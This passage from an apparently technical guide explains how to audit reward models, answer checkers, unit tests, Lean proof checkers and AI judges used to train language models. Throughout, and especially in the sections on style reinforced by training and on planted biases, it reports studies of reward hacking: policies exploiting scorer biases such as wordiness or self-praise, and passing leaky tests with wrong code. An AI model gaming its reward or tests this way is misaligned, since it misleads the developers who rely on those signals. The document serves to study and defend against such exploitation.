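The final answer is correct, but step 3 is invalid, because the same cancelling would turn 26/64 into 2/4. A benchmark that labels only final answers would count this solution as good, so it would not penalize a process reward model that gave step 3 a high score. Math-Shepherd-style labels have the same weakness. Almost every continuation from step 3 would reach the known answer, so the step would get a label close to 1.

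*ProcessBench* (2025), by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, uses math solutions in which experts marked the earliest wrong step. The scorer has to identify that step or report that no step is wrong. For the marble solution, only "step 3" counts as correct. A process reward model's answer is the first step whose score falls below a threshold.

The benchmark's main score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on solutions with an error and one on solutions without. If a model clears 90% of the sound solutions but finds the error in only 50% of the others, its score is

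$$\frac{2 \times 0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 + 0.5} = 0.64$$

A model that never reports an error gets zero. An ordinary average of the two accuracies would have given it 50%.

Testing whether a scorer can find the earliest error reveals little about which kinds of error it misses. *PRMBench* (2025), by Song, Su and colleagues, alters correct solutions to introduce particular faults, such as a redundant step, circular reasoning or a missing condition, and labels each step. Separate results for each fault can show, for example, that a scorer detects contradictions but rewards redundant steps. However, the planted faults may differ from a policy's own mistakes.

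### What a benchmark score can miss

Malik and colleagues also found that reward models detect planted errors more easily than errors that models make unprompted. They produced more than half of their factuality items by instructing models to make subtle errors, but a policy in training makes its errors unprompted. A good factuality score may therefore overstate how well a reward model will detect errors in training.

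Benchmark answers also stay fixed while the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a process reward model that was trained once, left unchanged, and lost accuracy as reinforcement learning went on. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark can't reveal reward hacking, in which a policy learns to exploit a scorer's mistakes. Their 22 models had never trained against the judges under test, so they hadn't learned to exploit those judges' mistakes.

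A benchmark that mixes answers from different models can penalise a fault that matters less in training. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly prefer text from the language model they are based on. On a benchmark, this preference lowers the reward model's score whenever its base model wrote a bad answer and another model wrote the good one. In a GRPO group, every answer comes from the same policy, so a uniform preference for its style would cancel out.

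Overlap with training data can raise a benchmark score without making the reward model or judge any better. Yan and colleagues drew on public sets such as MATH and GSM8K without separating those sets' training and test questions, so a judge may have seen many of the problems before. One of their sources, DeepMath-103K, also supplied the problems for their own training experiment. PPE, another reward-model benchmark, takes part of its test from MATH and four other public evaluations. New prompts help only until developers can train on them. Malik and colleagues suggest that developers may have optimised for the original RewardBench, because scores on the old and new versions agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own, which they had not tuned to either.

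AI-made labels can favour scorers that tend to agree with the labeller. GPT-4o sorted the factuality answers in RewardBench 2, and Malik and colleagues dropped the 30% or so of items on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed and only spot-checked the rest. This leaves in any mistake that both models make, and removes many of the items that are hardest to judge. GPT-4o's labelling may have affected one of their own results. They trained reward models from the same base on two sets of preferences. The one trained on the Tulu set, whose preferences came from GPT-4o, scored 74.3 on factuality, against 62.9 for the one trained on the Skywork set. The Tulu data may simply be better for factual questions, but a reward model that had learned GPT-4o's judgements would also do well on a test GPT-4o had labelled. Only human labels on the same items could distinguish the two explanations.

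A benchmark stops distinguishing good reward models and judges once most of them score near the maximum. In 2025, the leading reward model on RewardBench 2 already scored 98.4 on Focus and 96.7 on Safety. On the ordinary VerifyBench, GPT-OSS-120B scored 95.85% and Qwen3-32B 95.80%, a difference of one answer in 2,000. At these scores, some of the remaining errors may be labeling mistakes, and an auditor will learn more from reading the disputed items than from comparing scores.

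## Auditing answer checkers, unit tests and proof checkers

A program that checks answers gives the same verdict every time it sees the same output. This makes it look more objective than a reward model or an AI judge, but it also means that a fault in the program recurs whenever the same kind of output comes up. Gupta and Joshi identify four places where errors can enter:

| Source of error | Example with the marble question | How to look for it |
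|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | The key says "1/3" | Have a person review disagreements with the key |
| Extraction and settings | The program picks out "3/6" from the working instead of the final "1/2" | Compare the extracted text with the policy's final answer |
| The check itself | The program treats "0.5" and "1/2" as different | Submit answers whose correct verdict is certain |
| Access | The policy's code can change the file that holds the key | Run the checker separately and compare its files before and after |

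Answer checkers err mostly by rejecting good answers, and unit tests by accepting bad programs. Gupta and Joshi add that the more common error depends on what a checker tests and who built it, so an auditor should look for both kinds.

### Testing answer checkers with equivalent rewrites

An auditor can find wrong rejections without labelling any answers, by rewriting a reference answer in a way that can't change its meaning and submitting the result to the checker. If the key is "1/2", a checker that rejects "1/2" followed by a full stop has made an error. Rewrites that do change the meaning, such as adding one to a number, test for wrong acceptances in the same way.

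*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) applied 43 rewriting rules to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checker configurations. It scored each checker only on the forms of answer that checker is meant to handle. It also separated rejections from crashes and time-outs, because otherwise a checker that crashed on every wrong answer would seem to have correctly rejected them all. The table shows the results for rewrites that kept the meaning.

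| Checker | Accepted | Returned a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| String normalizer from DeepSeekMath | 95.2% | 100% |
| Cascade that compares text, then numbers, then algebra | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 100% |

The four percentages aren't perfectly comparable, because the checkers handle different forms and so were each tested on between 22,953 and 31,266 rewrites. Even so, the two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of rewrites, so readers can't tell how strict the reward was if a paper names only the library. The cascade was right about every rewrite it could judge, so it needs a better parser. Math-Verify needs better rules for cleaning up and comparing answers.

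Changes to whitespace or punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the wrong rejections by Math-Verify's default setting. Xin concludes that most of the problem is easy to fix, but the 93.0% figure depends heavily on the mix of rewrites tested. Half of the rewrites changed whitespace or punctuation, and the checker rejected 37.2% of those. It rejected a similar share of the rewrites of sets, 37.5%, but there were far fewer of them. To estimate how many correct answers the checker would reject in training, an auditor should weight each rejection rate by how often the policy writes correct answers in that form. If 4% of the policy's correct answers had stray punctuation and the checker rejected 37% of those, it would reject about 1.5% of all correct answers because of punctuation.

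The rewrites that changed the meaning exposed a false positive in the cascade, which accepts any number within 0.01% of the key. It accepted every off-by-one answer when the key was 10,000 or more, and none when the key was smaller. The overall rate of 16.0% does not show this threshold. The fault would be hard to exploit because a policy has to be almost right to benefit, but the reward would never discourage an off-by-one mistake in a large count.

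Faults can also arise before the checker compares an answer with the reference. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes one checker that lost an exponent while parsing an answer and another that sometimes stalled. Its developers also found that parsing a reference answer directly could change the expression, so they first put the reference answer in a box, as the policy does with its own answers. A sensible first test is therefore to submit every reference answer unchanged and inspect the parser's output.

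### Re-checking rejected answers

Rewrites cover only the variations that someone thought of, so the auditor also needs to examine answers that a model wrote. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times. Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker, rejected 226,000 answers with a boxed result. Xu and colleagues had two language models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini, recheck these and counted an answer as correct only if both models accepted it. By that standard, 87,000 of the rejected answers (38.5%) were correct.

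Xu and colleagues read 200 of the 87,000 and found one mistake. They did not report a similar check of the answers that the two models had rejected, so the true share could be higher. The figure is much lower as a share of correct answers. There were about a million answers in total, so if nearly all the accepted ones were right, the checker rejected roughly one correct answer in ten. The most common cause of wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by formatting and by differences in notation, such as an interval instead of an inequality. When Xu and colleagues later trained two models on hard problems, wrong rejections made up about 20% of all answers.

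In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured the precision and recall of three popular rule-based checkers. They collected 8,000 answers to problems from four mathematics training sets and used GPT-4o to label whether each answer matched the key. These labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on 1,000 examples (kappa 0.93). All three checkers had a precision above 99% on answers from a strong reasoning model. Their average recall was only 86%, and it fell to 78% on Skywork-OR1, a harder problem set. On general science questions, recall was below 60%.

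Recall also fell as the models writing the answers became stronger. Huang and colleagues attribute this to difficult problems that only stronger models solve. They say the answers to these problems are more complicated and harder for rules to match. An audit that uses a weak model's answers will therefore probably underestimate how many correct answers the checker rejects later in training.

Both studies compared answers with the answer key, so their error rates leave out most mistakes in the key itself. The high precision figure also comes from mathematics problems with short answers. For other subjects, the auditor should have someone read a sample of both accepted and rejected answers.

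### Expanding a test suite

Suppose a programming task is to find the largest number in a list, and all three of its tests use only positive numbers. A program that starts from zero and keeps the larger value at each step passes all three, but it returns 0 for a list of negative numbers. A fourth test using such a list would catch the error. Expanded test suites add many inputs of this kind. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that made HumanEval's suite 80 times larger, which lowered measured pass rates by as much as 28.9%.

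To audit a suite this way, the auditor samples programs from the policy, runs them on the original and extra tests, and examines those that pass only the original tests. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested whether the errors such an audit finds affect training. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the outcomes and the criteria for judging them before seeing any results.

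Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP collection. In the leaky runs, a program earned a reward by passing the task's original tests, usually about three. In the hardened runs, it had to pass about 105 automatically generated tests from the MBPP+ extension. Both sets of runs used the same tasks, training settings and five random seeds, and each run lasted 400 steps. Zhang then tested all the models on 292 other tasks, using the MBPP+ tests.

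The leaky runs earned 8.37 percentage points more training reward than the hardened runs but scored 0.20 points lower on the held-out tasks, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 lower. Zhang had decided in advance to accept a loss below 1.5 points, and the result met that standard. But training had raised held-out scores by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+, so a loss of 0.74 points would be a substantial part of the gain. The experiment rules out large damage in short runs of a small model, but it does not show that leaky tests are harmless.

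Zhang found no sign that the policy was learning to exploit the tests. About 15% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, and that share stayed level during training. The untrained models already produced most of the same characteristic wrong outputs. In groups with both good and bad passing programs, every passing program got the same advantage, so training did not favor the bad ones. But in 11.9% of the groups with any passing program, every program that passed was a false positive. Zhang later ran 800-step versions with two other model families, and the share of such groups did not grow in either, although a moderate rise could easily have gone undetected in one of them.

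### Predicting the leaks before training

Before each set of runs, Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs for every task and scored them with both the original tests and the extra ones. A task's leakiness was the share of programs that failed the extra tests, out of those that passed the original tests. If ten programs passed the original tests and four of those failed the extra tests, the leakiness was 0.4.

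The audit predicted which tasks would produce false positives during training. Across 216 tasks, the rank correlation between leakiness and the share of rewarded programs that were false positives was 0.80, and in the other two model families it was 0.81 and 0.70. On the 77 training tasks that the audit had marked as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

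Sixteen samples are enough to rank tasks by leakiness, but not to show that a task has no leaks. On a hard task, only four of the 16 programs might pass the original tests. If all four also pass the extra tests, the true leakiness could still be as high as 0.60. Programs written during training later revealed leaks in 74 tasks that had appeared to have none. An auditor should therefore sample more programs for tasks that the model seldom solves, and repeat the audit during training.

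The extra tests were not a perfect reference either. Zhang classified all 2,821 false positives from the main experiment under written rules and confirmed that 47.57% contained wrong code, with an interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. Many of the others had failed because an extra test was faulty, used an invalid input or required a particular convention. Under an earlier version of the rules, the share with wrong code was 68.84%, and it fell as Zhang found more faults in the tests. A program that fails an expanded suite therefore needs investigation before it counts as a proven false positive.

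### Human review of software tests

In OpenAI's 2026 audits of two software benchmarks, expert reviewers found faulty tests. The benchmarks evaluate models rather than train them, but tests with the same faults would give wrong rewards during training. One of the benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 repair tasks from public code repositories, and each task's tests come from the developers' own repair. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts.

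They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details, such as a function name, that the task description never mentioned. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the description left out. One task, for example, described a single bug, but its tests came from a fix for three bugs. The other 5.1% had various faults. Because OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed, 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks had no faults, the overall rate would be 16.4%.

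Examining failures is a good way to find tests that reject correct work, but it will miss many tests that accept incorrect work. Gupta and Joshi cite a separate study in which more than a quarter of the sampled tasks from the same benchmark accepted a repair known to be wrong. An auditor has to examine both failures and successes to find both kinds of error.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of 731 tasks. AI agents that could run the code reviewed the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, forming their own opinions before seeing the automated analysis, and their review identified 249 broken tasks. Neither review covered the 445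 tasks that the filter had passed.

The reviews differed most on tests that check too little. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. This is the more worrying kind of fault for a training reward because incomplete work can pass, so an auditor who relies on agents should still have people look for missing tests.

### Proof checkers and the intended problem

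Lean's kernel checks proofs only against the formal statement, so a mistake in writing that statement can go unnoticed. Take the claim that (n − 1) + 1 = n for every positive whole number n. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and subtraction stops there, so 0 − 1 is 0. If the formal version leaves out "positive", it includes the case n = 0, where the equation becomes 1 = 0. The statement is then false, and no honest attempt to prove it earns any reward. Other mistakes make a statement too easy to prove. For example, if its assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them.

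Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for such faults in 13 released versions of five Lean benchmarks. Some of their programs search for risky operations, such as division or subtraction of natural numbers, and issue a warning when they cannot prove the operation safe. Others look for counterexamples and contradictory assumptions. Together, the programs produced 4,833 findings, 398 of which came with a machine-checked proof of the fault. Neither number is an error rate, because many problems appear in several versions and one problem can trigger several warnings. One benchmark, ProverBench, accounts for 208 of the 398 proven faults.

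These programs can't detect a statement that is valid but answers a different question. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tried using language models to do so on 92 labelled problems. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the labelled errors, but only 24% of its reports were correct, so an expert would have to read about four reports to find one real error. It was better at spotting wrong definitions than mistranslated goals or assumptions. The audit prompt in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) suggests the more concrete approach of proving or disproving special cases of the formal theorem.

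Attempts to prove a statement can also expose faults in it. If models fail to prove a statement, it may be hard or impossible to prove. For *MathlibLemma* (2026), a collection of new formal conjectures, expert formalizers tried to prove a sample of the statements that models had not solved. They proved enough to show that many were valid, but some lacked boundary conditions that mathematicians take for granted. A surprisingly short proof is also a reason to check the statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how the AI system Aristotle resolved a problem posed by Paul Erdős by proving a weaker version than he had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistake in the formal statement until the trivial proof appeared.

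In a small test, Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements with proven faults. Two theorem-proving models had solved none of the originals. After the corrections, one model solved three and the other solved two. Repairing statements that were too weak lowered pass rates. Faults that lower the pass rate and faults that raise it can partly cancel out in an average, so a plausible overall pass rate is poor evidence that the statements are sound.

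The software around the kernel also needs auditing. A bug in older versions of Lean let some proofs appear to succeed without the normal kernel check, and at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using a patched version and inspecting which axioms, or unproved assumptions, each accepted proof relies on. Systems that translate ordinary answers into Lean before checking them add another source of error. Gupta and Joshi cite one such system with a precision of 84.5%.

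### Repairs and the errors they add

To reduce wrong rejections, Huang and colleagues had a small language model recheck each answer that the rules rejected. In their static tests, this raised recall by about 3 points and kept precision above 98%. Training took 25.7% longer. The small model can only turn rejections into acceptances, so every verdict it wrongly changes becomes a false positive, which a policy may learn to trigger.

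Repairing tests by hand is practical if a few tasks cause most of the errors. In Zhang's experiment, 18 of the 250 tasks accounted for about half of the false positives. Finding the faults can take more work than fixing them. OpenAI's two audits required at least 828 and 1,430 individual reviews by engineers. Using language models to write tests takes less work, but the tests are unreliable. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of such tests rejected the known correct solution.

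Running the reference solution on every new test will catch that error, but not a test that requires an arbitrary detail of the reference solution, so the auditor should also try correct programs written in different ways. The auditor should usually keep the old tests when adding new ones. Zhang's hardened runs used only the extra tests, and 1.4% of the programs they rewarded failed the original tests.

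Repairing formal statements requires someone who knows both the mathematics and Lean. A language model can reduce the number of warnings that person has to read, but the most accurate one in Ammanamanchi and colleagues' test discarded about one in seven real warnings. Statements can change meaning again when someone adapts them to a newer version of Lean or its mathematics library, and several versions of the same benchmark are often in use at once. Developers should therefore record the exact version of the statements, library and checker, and repeat the audit after changing any of them.

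## Testing AI judges for bias and rubrics for missing criteria

Unlike a checker, an AI judge has no code that an auditor can read to see what it rewards. Its instructions don't reveal which features of an answer affect its verdicts either, so the auditor has to find out by experiment. In a controlled perturbation, the auditor changes one feature that should not matter, keeps the rest of the answer fixed, and measures how often the verdict changes.

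### Changing one feature at a time

Answer order is the simplest feature to test because the texts stay the same. Suppose a judge compares 200 pairs of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time. For 160 pairs it picks the same answer both times. For 30 it picks whichever answer came first, and for 10 whichever came second. Its choice therefore changes for 40 of the 200 pairs, a flip rate of 20%.

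A high flip rate alone doesn't prove a bias towards one position, because a judge that chose at random on close pairs would also give inconsistent verdicts. But random choices would split the 40 pairs about evenly between the two positions, and a split as uneven as 30 to 10 would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, so this judge favours the first answer. If its output is partly random, the auditor should also repeat some pairs in the same order to see how many verdicts change on the same input.

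| Feature | What the auditor changes | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Answer order | Which answer comes first | Both texts |
| Length | Adds sentences that repeat earlier points | Every claim and every error |
| Formatting | Removes headings, bullets and bold type | The wording |
| Paraphrase | Rewords each sentence | The meaning and the steps |
| Model family | Has models from two families reword the same answer | The content |

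Model family is the hardest feature to isolate, because answers from different models usually differ in quality as well as style. A judge might prefer its own family's answers in 58% of pairs because those answers are better. If experts prefer them in only 50% of the same pairs, the judge's preference exceeds the experts' by 8 percentage points. Malik and colleagues' reward models had only a slight preference of this kind.

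In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) used perturbed versions of the same comparison to train a judge to ignore order, length and formatting. They also checked whether a judge gives answer A a higher score than B but chooses B in a direct comparison. The finished judge agreed with human labels on 76.8% of one test set, and a version trained without the debiasing stage agreed on 75.7%. This small difference doesn't measure how much bias the stage removed, because agreement can stay almost level while flip rates change. An auditor should directly measure how often the judge's verdict flips when only order, length or formatting changes.

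For scorers that give numbers, the auditor measures the change in score instead. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Under Attack* with two process reward models for mathematics, using solutions from ProcessBench. Scores ran from 0 to 1.

| Change to the problem or solution | Should the score fall? | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | No | −0.01 | −0.02 |
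| Make it wordier | No | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make it more concise | No | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Change the numbers in the question only | Yes | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an unfounded assumption | Yes | −0.78 | −0.15 |

The last two rows are a necessary control, because a scorer that gave every solution 0.9 would pass all the other tests. Unfounded assumptions changed the Skywork model's scores only slightly, but this may not be a serious fault, because some of the assumptions could have been harmless. In one published example, the added text assumes that two numbers are greater than 20, and the calculation then continues as before. The model estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, and an assumption that the solution never uses need not lower that chance.

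An average change in score can also hide large changes in opposite directions, so the auditor should report the spread of the changes. Even a small, consistent bias can matter under GRPO. Suppose eight answers to a prompt are equally good, but four of them get 0.83 instead of 0.80 because they are wordier. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so the wordy answers get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, just as they would if the wordy answers were right and the others were wrong.

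A scorer that ignores extra words may still react to extra steps. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested five process reward models on 4,687 solutions, changing the solutions in ways that didn't affect their correctness labels. They distinguish step inflation from a loss of sensitivity to errors, because a scorer can have either fault without the other. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM was the most susceptible to step inflation, with an inflation rate of 47.6%.

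### Style that training has reinforced

The solutions in these tests had not been optimized against the scorer. To see what such optimization would change, Tiwari and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on AIME 2024 problems with a smaller Skywork process reward model as the only reward. They then collected its solutions to AIME 2025 problems and had them rephrased without changing the mathematics.

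The untrained policy had an average reward of 0.246 and the trained one 0.641. Rephrasing reduced the trained policy's reward to 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared was therefore

$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} = 43\%$$

The other 57% may not have been better reasoning, because accuracy on the training problems peaked at only 3% to 4% while the reward on them rose above 0.8. The 43% attributed to style may also be slightly too high, because it comes from comparing rephrased solutions from the trained policy with original solutions from the untrained one. If rephrasing would have lowered the untrained policy's reward by 0.02, about the loss in the earlier test, the share due to style would be 38%. The result comes from one small policy and one small reward model, so other combinations could give very different figures.

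The Qwen reward model had been steadier than the other under rephrasing, but training against it went even worse. The reward reached its maximum within 100 steps while accuracy fell to zero. Passing a perturbation test on ordinary outputs is therefore weak evidence that a scorer is safe to train against. The auditor should repeat the test on outputs from a short trial run. Gupta and Joshi also report that some judges approve responses that have no content.

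### Finding biases that nobody listed

Perturbation tests only find biases that someone thought to test for. To find others, the auditor can compare outputs with high and low rewards. The best pairs are answers to the same prompt that experts consider equally good but the judge scores very differently, because neither topic nor quality can explain the gap in scores.

A person or a language model reads some of these pairs and suggests what the high-scoring answers have in common, such as often beginning by restating the question. The auditor then counts how often that feature appears in pairs the reader has not seen, because if the reader suggests 40 features, about two will probably pass a 5% significance test by chance. If the feature is still more common in the high-scoring answers, the auditor adds it to some answers and removes it from others, as in any perturbation test, to find out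 whether it causes the higher scores.

Explanations from judges can also help. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a training judge accepted a criterion that all three judges on their panel rejected. GPT-5.4 read both sides' explanations and wrote one sentence on why the training judge had gone wrong, and Mahmoud and colleagues grouped these sentences by type. Three types of mistake emerged:

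- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them.
- In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something that the answer only implied or left out.
- In 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea, or a mention of the right topic, instead of the exact claim.

A weak judge and a strong one made almost the same mix of mistakes, although the weak judge made about seven times as many. This suggests tests an auditor could run on any judge, such as deleting one part of a two-part answer and checking that the verdict changes. But GPT-5.4 was also on the panel, so mistakes it shares with the training judge would not appear in the list.

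### An experiment with planted biases

It is difficult to know whether an auditor has found every bias in a real judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding known biases to a judge. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scored each answer against its rubric. A second copy looked for a particular feature, and the reward became

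$$r = r_{\text{rubric}} + 0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is not. The four features were specific words, a particular output format, blessing phrases and praise of the answer itself. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each of them on two sets of tasks, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medicine. They dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which two measures both passed a threshold: the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result.

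| Tasks | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio before exploitation | Exploitation began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Output format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| VerInstruct | Blessing phrases | – | Not exploited |
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
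| HealthBench | Output format | – | Not exploited |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. If 30 of 100 good answers and 20 of 100 poor ones had the feature, it would be (30/70)/(20/80), or 1.7. Features with higher odds ratios were generally exploited sooner. Wang and colleagues propose that ordinary learning reinforces a feature that tends to accompany good answers, so the policy soon produces it often enough to collect the bonus. Six runs is a small sample, and how common each feature was at the start could also explain some of the differences. The researchers suggest that the two runs without exploitation had none because the feature was rare, and longer training might have changed that result.

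Once exploitation had begun, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps in five of the six runs. The exception was the output format. The policy could produce it only 66% of the time even when told to, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Changing the size of the bonus hardly affected how fast the format spread.

The damage was clear on tests close to the training task. On IFBench, which tests instruction following, the untrained model scored 31.7, a model trained without a planted bias scored 33.3, and the model trained to praise itself scored 23.7. On Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers to general questions, the self-praising model scored 10.5, slightly more than the untrained model's 10.3. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge rewards some of the same features, in which case its scores would have hidden the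 fault.

They also built an auditor, a language model that can search the training logs and run its own calculations. It had access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compared early and late answers, proposed a feature that might explain the rising scores, measured how common that feature was, and narrowed down when it began to spread. The best version found the bias in all six exploited runs. Its estimate of when the bias began to spread fell within the range given by the 12 pairs of thresholds in four runs, and was five and six steps early in the other two. Two simpler monitors, which examined one step at a time, each missed the bias in three of the six runs.

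This is encouraging for automated auditing, but the test was easier than a real audit because each run had a single planted bias with a large, all-or-nothing bonus. The comparison also included only runs in which exploitation occurred, so it doesn't measure how often the auditor would raise a false alarm. A developer could adapt the experiment by planting a bias in one copy of the real judge, leaving other copies unaltered, and checking whether the auditing team can tell them apart.

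### Wrong verdicts, missing criteria and bad totals

The earlier chest pain rubric assigned 5 points to advising emergency care, 3 to asking about medication and −2 to naming a diagnosis with certainty. A reward based on it could go wrong in three ways, and each needs its own test.

| Fault | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The judge misapplies a criterion | It accepts a reply that mentions medication but asks nothing about it | Have an expert or a stronger judge apply the same criterion to the same reply |
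| The rubric lacks a criterion | Nothing penalizes a false statement about symptoms | Add a serious false statement to a good reply and see whether the score falls |
| The total combines the criteria badly | A reply that omits emergency care scores as much as one that advises it | Compare the totals of replies that do and don't meet the most important criterion |

If adding a false statement to a response doesn't change its score, the auditor has to check whether any criterion in the rubric covers that statement. The judge is at fault if one does, and otherwise the rubric is missing a criterion.

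*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a simple version of the first test. It measures the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met but a stronger judge from another model family rejects. Experts should check a sample of the stronger judge's verdicts, as with any AI judge used as a reference.

### How accurate judges are on single criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues compared several candidate training judges with their panel's majority verdict on answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts.

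| Judge | Medical: wrongly accepted | Medical: wrongly rejected | Science: wrongly accepted | Science: wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

These are shares of all verdicts (with the agreement rate, they add up to 100%), so the false-positive rates are higher. If the panel rejected 60% of the medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini's false-positive rate would be 10.3/60, or 17%.

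Mahmoud and colleagues then trained policies with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B as judges. Every 25 steps, they measured what share of the criteria newly accepted by the judge, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The rise is better evidence of exploitation than the starting level, because the judge's verdict on many newly accepted criteria changed by chance. They trained each configuration only once, so they could not measure variation between runs.

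*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on individual criteria, using 3,486 examples that each contain an instruction, a model's response, one criterion and a verdict. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria the response meets and its accuracy on those the response fails. This equals (1 + J)/2, so guessing scores 50%. On the 1,452 hard examples, 12 judges scored between 55.65% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 84.81% (o3). GPT-4o scored 84.41% on the easy examples but only 55.97% on the hard ones, a J of 0.12.

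These figures cover only disputed criteria, so they don't estimate accuracy on an ordinary rubric. Pan and colleagues first had four models grade whole lists of criteria and dropped every criterion on which all four agreed. The models then judged the remaining criteria one at a time, and examples on which they now agreed went into the easy set. The other examples went into the hard set if two further reviews, by o3 and DeepSeek-R1, gave the same label, and were discarded if they didn't. Its role in labelling may partly explain o3's top score. In an earlier trial, this procedure matched human labels on 85.4% of disputed cases, so even a perfect judge might score only about 85% on the hard set.

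How the judge receives the rubric also matters. Pan and colleagues compared two judges on a sample of the examples.

| How the judge works | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria together, verdicts only | 60.95% | 63.40% |
| All criteria together, with reasons first | 69.90% | 70.44% |
| One criterion at a time, verdict only | 68.95% | 75.47% |
| One criterion at a time, with reasons first | 77.38% | 82.17% |

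Judging one criterion at a time probably helps less on ordinary rubrics. The benchmark consists of criteria on which models disagreed when they graded whole lists, and the easy labels come from judging those criteria one at a time, so the selection favours that method. The method also needs a separate call for each criterion. Asking the judge to give reasons before its verdict helped in both settings, and the selection doesn't explain that gain as easily.

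In another comparison, three judges graded the same model's responses. When they judged the whole list of criteria at once without giving reasons, the model's score ranged from 55% to 80% across judges. When they judged one criterion at a time and gave reasons, the range narrowed to between 62% and 74%. Judges also found some kinds of criteria harder than others. For example, GPT-4o was right on only 61.3% of criteria about the order of items. A program should replace the judge where it can check such a rule.

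### A better judge with the same rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel compare the untrained model with the medical model trained using GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger of the two training judges. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. A stronger training judge reduced the harm. Overall quality fell by 0.95 points in medicine and 0.31 in science, compared with 2.26 and 1.65 for the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini.

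The weighting of the rubrics probably explains this. About 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% to criteria that required claims to be true or unwanted material to be absent. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. The answers became longer and made more incorrect claims. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that this evidence is correlational. Retraining with added penalties for false or irrelevant claims would test the explanation more directly.

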